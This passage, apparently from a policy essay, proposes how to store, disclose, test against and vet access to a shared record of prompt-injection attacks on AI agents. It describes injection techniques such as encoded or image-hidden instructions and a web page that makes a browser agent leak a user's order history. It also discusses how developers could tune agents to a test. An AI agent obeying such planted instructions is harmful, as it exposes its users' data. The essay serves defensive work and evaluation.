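Images give slightly better protection. Unit 42 shows most of its payloads as screenshots, which an agent that reads only text can't see. Other agents can read text in images, and the scam page aimed at advert checkers relied on this by putting some of its instructions in an image. Screenshots are also inconvenient for blind readers and for researchers who need the exact characters. The protection is easy to undo by accident. For example, Unit 42 spells out a destructive command in the text beside one of its screenshots.

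Encoding a payload would hide it from software that searches for exact phrases, but many models can decode common formats. Some of the scam page's injections were encoded and depended on models decoding them. Encryption is much safer, because a model can't read the text without the key. Malware researchers often share samples in password-protected archives, partly so that nobody opens a sample by accident.

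A login wall keeps out ordinary crawlers, including Common Crawl, so it would help keep payloads out of the text companies use to train models. A robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which parts of a site they may visit, is weaker because AI agents don't consistently respect it. But a login doesn't stop an agent working in a browser where its user has already signed in.

The best arrangement would probably combine a login with encrypted files, and keep payloads off the pages that describe them. The operators should also write the public descriptions themselves. If they printed a site owner's appeal word for word, an attacker could put an injection in an appeal and use the record to deliver it.

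### A release scheme

The following scheme is an inference from these risks and from how existing schemes share security data.

| Who | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Statistics, technique descriptions and facts about the sensors | Monthly, plus short urgent notices |
| Makers of affected agents | The payload, the saved page and results for their own agent | Immediately |
| Vetted defenders and evaluators | Payloads, saved pages and labels | After seven days, or immediately if no maker needs time to act |
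| Anyone testing an agent | A score on a held-out set, without the texts | On request |

A week is close to existing practice. Microsoft's early-warning programme gives security companies in one tier 24 hours' notice before its monthly fixes, and companies in a more advanced tier five days. The operators could extend the week to 30 days if an agent's maker named an ordinary software fault and a date for repairing it. Retraining a model to resist injections in general should not qualify for an extension, because it may never be finished.

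A crude template, such as the endless string that Khodayari and colleagues found on about a thousand hosts, should have one entry covering all its sightings. No agent maker would need a private warning, since limiting the length of an agent's replies is an obvious defence. Vetted users could have the exact wording at once. The public could have it soon afterwards in a separate file, since withholding text that is already on so many servers would protect nobody.

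The entry should also say that most of those hosts came from searches for known phrases, so that nobody uses the host count to estimate how common the template is.

A new technique that works against a popular agent needs more care. Suppose a company finds in its logs that a web page made the company's browser agent send a user's order history to a stranger.

- On day 0, the company removes the user's details and submits the page. The operators replay it 40 times on a test copy of the agent, which leaks fake data 12 times. They then find that the page also works on two other companies' agents and send each of those companies the payload with its own results.
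- On day 2, they publish a notice that browser agents with access to shopping accounts face a new attack, and suggest disconnecting those accounts. They don't name the agents or explain the trick.
- On day 7, vetted users receive the payload and the page, but not the list of agents it beat. One company has repaired a fault by then, and the other two have only blocked the wording.
- In the next monthly release, the operators describe the technique in general terms. They keep some variants for the held-out set.

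The day 2 notice has to be vague because a model can write working attacks from a description of the technique, as Abdelnabi and colleagues found. The delay leaves users of agents outside the scheme exposed for a week. Disconnecting an account may protect them, but only if they see the notice.

### Testing without downloading

For a held-out test, an evaluator would connect an agent to the operators' server, which would supply user requests, saved pages and fake accounts. A program would check what the agent did and return totals for each group of techniques. Dziemian and colleagues already offer something similar. Their public kit omits only the attack texts, so researchers can set up the scenarios and try their own attacks, then request a run on the full set.

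The attacks can still leak under this arrangement. The evaluator never sees them, but the agent has to process them, so they also reach any company whose servers run the agent's model. If that company keeps logs, it could train on the attacks before the next test. The operators could forbid this by contract, but they should still retire part of the set after each test. They should also leave out attacks they have already sent to an agent's maker, or a good score may only show that the maker used them.

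Returning a result for each attack would let a developer adjust an agent until it passed. Returning only the total from a random selection of attacks reveals much less. If 20 of 400 attacks succeed, the estimated success rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The developer then couldn't tell a small improvement from luck, which makes it harder to tune an agent to the test.

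A single total could also make a strong agent look safer than it would be against the best attackers. The full set of 2,679 contains many more attacks that beat weak models than attacks that beat strong ones, and only 2.5% of the set worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The operators should therefore report separate scores for attacks that have beaten strong agents.

### Vetting, funding and leaks

Microsoft admits members to its programme at its sole discretion, and they send back data on the attacks they see. Microsoft's control over membership is reasonable when the flaws are in its own products, but no single company should be able to exclude its rivals from a record that covers many companies' agents.

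A university or non-profit could run the vetting, with a panel drawn from agent makers, evaluators, small developers and website owners. Applicants would say who they are, what defensive or research purpose they have, and how they would store the files. A student could apply through a supervisor. The panel should answer within a fixed time, explain refusals, and publish how many applicants of each kind it accepts, so outsiders can see whether small organisations are getting access.

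Microsoft's advanced tiers exclude companies with a legal duty to disclose what they learn, a rule that would not transfer well to the record. If the operators copied it literally, they might have to exclude every company that sells an agent in the EU, because manufacturers there must report exploited flaws to the authorities. They could instead ask members to declare such duties and, during the delay, send each member only what concerns its own agents.

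Agent makers benefit most from the record and should pay a large share of its cost, perhaps in proportion to how many people use their agents. Public money should cover much of the rest. A similar mix of sponsors, the UK's AI Security Institute and leading AI companies, supported the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, which offered $40,000 in prizes. But that contest lasted three weeks, and paying reviewers every year would be much harder.

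Funders should not get payloads earlier than other members who need them, and no funder should be so large that the operators couldn't risk offending it. Companies could pay for held-out tests, with a free allowance for students and small developers. Bethencourt and colleagues suggested charging for detailed reports to slow down attackers who are looking for sensors. Modest fees could therefore both raise money and hinder attackers, but high fees would keep out the people who have the fewest other sources of this information.

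Contracts give the operators some power after a leak. In 2012 Microsoft removed a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, from its programme for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and tightened its controls. According to Windows Central, Microsoft's contracts also forbid members from taking part in attacks, and it reviews members continuously. These measures work best when Microsoft can identify who broke the rules.

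The suspected SharePoint leak of 2025 was harder to trace. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Microsoft notified members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and that the first known attacks also came on 7 July. It's impossible to tell from the dates alone which notice leaked, if any did. Microsoft later restricted companies in some countries, which may have punished some that had leaked nothing.

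The operators could mark texts, as attackers do, by giving each member a payload with a different choice of synonyms. They could then trace a leaked copy to the member who received it. They would have to check that each version still worked and keep the original for anyone who needed the exact wording. Two members who compared copies could find the marks, and a leaker who rewrote the text would remove them, so a match would be stronger evidence that a member had leaked the text than the lack of a match would be that they hadn't.

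Once a payload leaks, the operators should end the delay, because attackers may have it and most defenders don't. They should warn all agent makers, give the text to vetted users, and replace any related items in the held-out set. They could suspend a suspected member while they investigate, but should expel that member only if they have evidence. They should also publish an account of the leak, even if they never find its source.

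### What evaluators need to know about the sensors

Evaluators can estimate how common injections are only if they know how the operators looked for them. For each type of sensor and each month, the operators should publish:

- how many pages or messages it examined
- how they chose those pages, and what they left out
- the detector's version and settings
- how many known injections the detector catches and how many clean pages it wrongly flags
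- how many injections, templates and hosts people confirmed

Khodayari and colleagues come close to this for their scan. They name the Common Crawl snapshot and explain that they divided its files among 50 processes, each taking every fiftieth file up to 25 million addresses. Another researcher could rebuild nearly the same sample and check whether the half the team processed resembles the half it didn't.

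The detector's performance matters because a count includes only the injections it caught. If people confirm 9 injections per million pages and the detector catches 60% of known injections, the corrected estimate is 9 / 0.6 = 15 per million pages. Even this estimate will be too low if the detector does worse on unfamiliar wordings, which is likely.

The choice of pages can matter even more. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injections among the 10,000 most popular websites, and the highest concentration among sites ranked between about 100,000th and 1,000,000th. Suppose popular sites have 1 injection per million pages and other sites have 20. A crawl that takes 10% of its pages from popular sites will find 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.1 per million. An agent that makes 90% of its visits to popular sites will encounter 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 per million. Using the crawl's rate to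 describe the agent's risk would overstate it about sixfold.

Publishing all this could let attackers identify the sensors. Bethencourt and colleagues give the example of a centre that reveals it monitors one large block of addresses out of 256. An attacker could then find the block with at most 256 probes instead of billions. The operators can safely publish full details of a scan of Common Crawl, because its archive is already public. For agents' logs and email systems, they should publish rounded totals for broad groups, such as shopping agents, and only when at least five companies contribute to a group.

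An evaluator who needed finer detail could send the operators a calculation to run on the private data. The operators would have to check each request against earlier ones. If an evaluator asked for the total in April and again in May, after one company had joined, the difference could reveal roughly what that company had seen.
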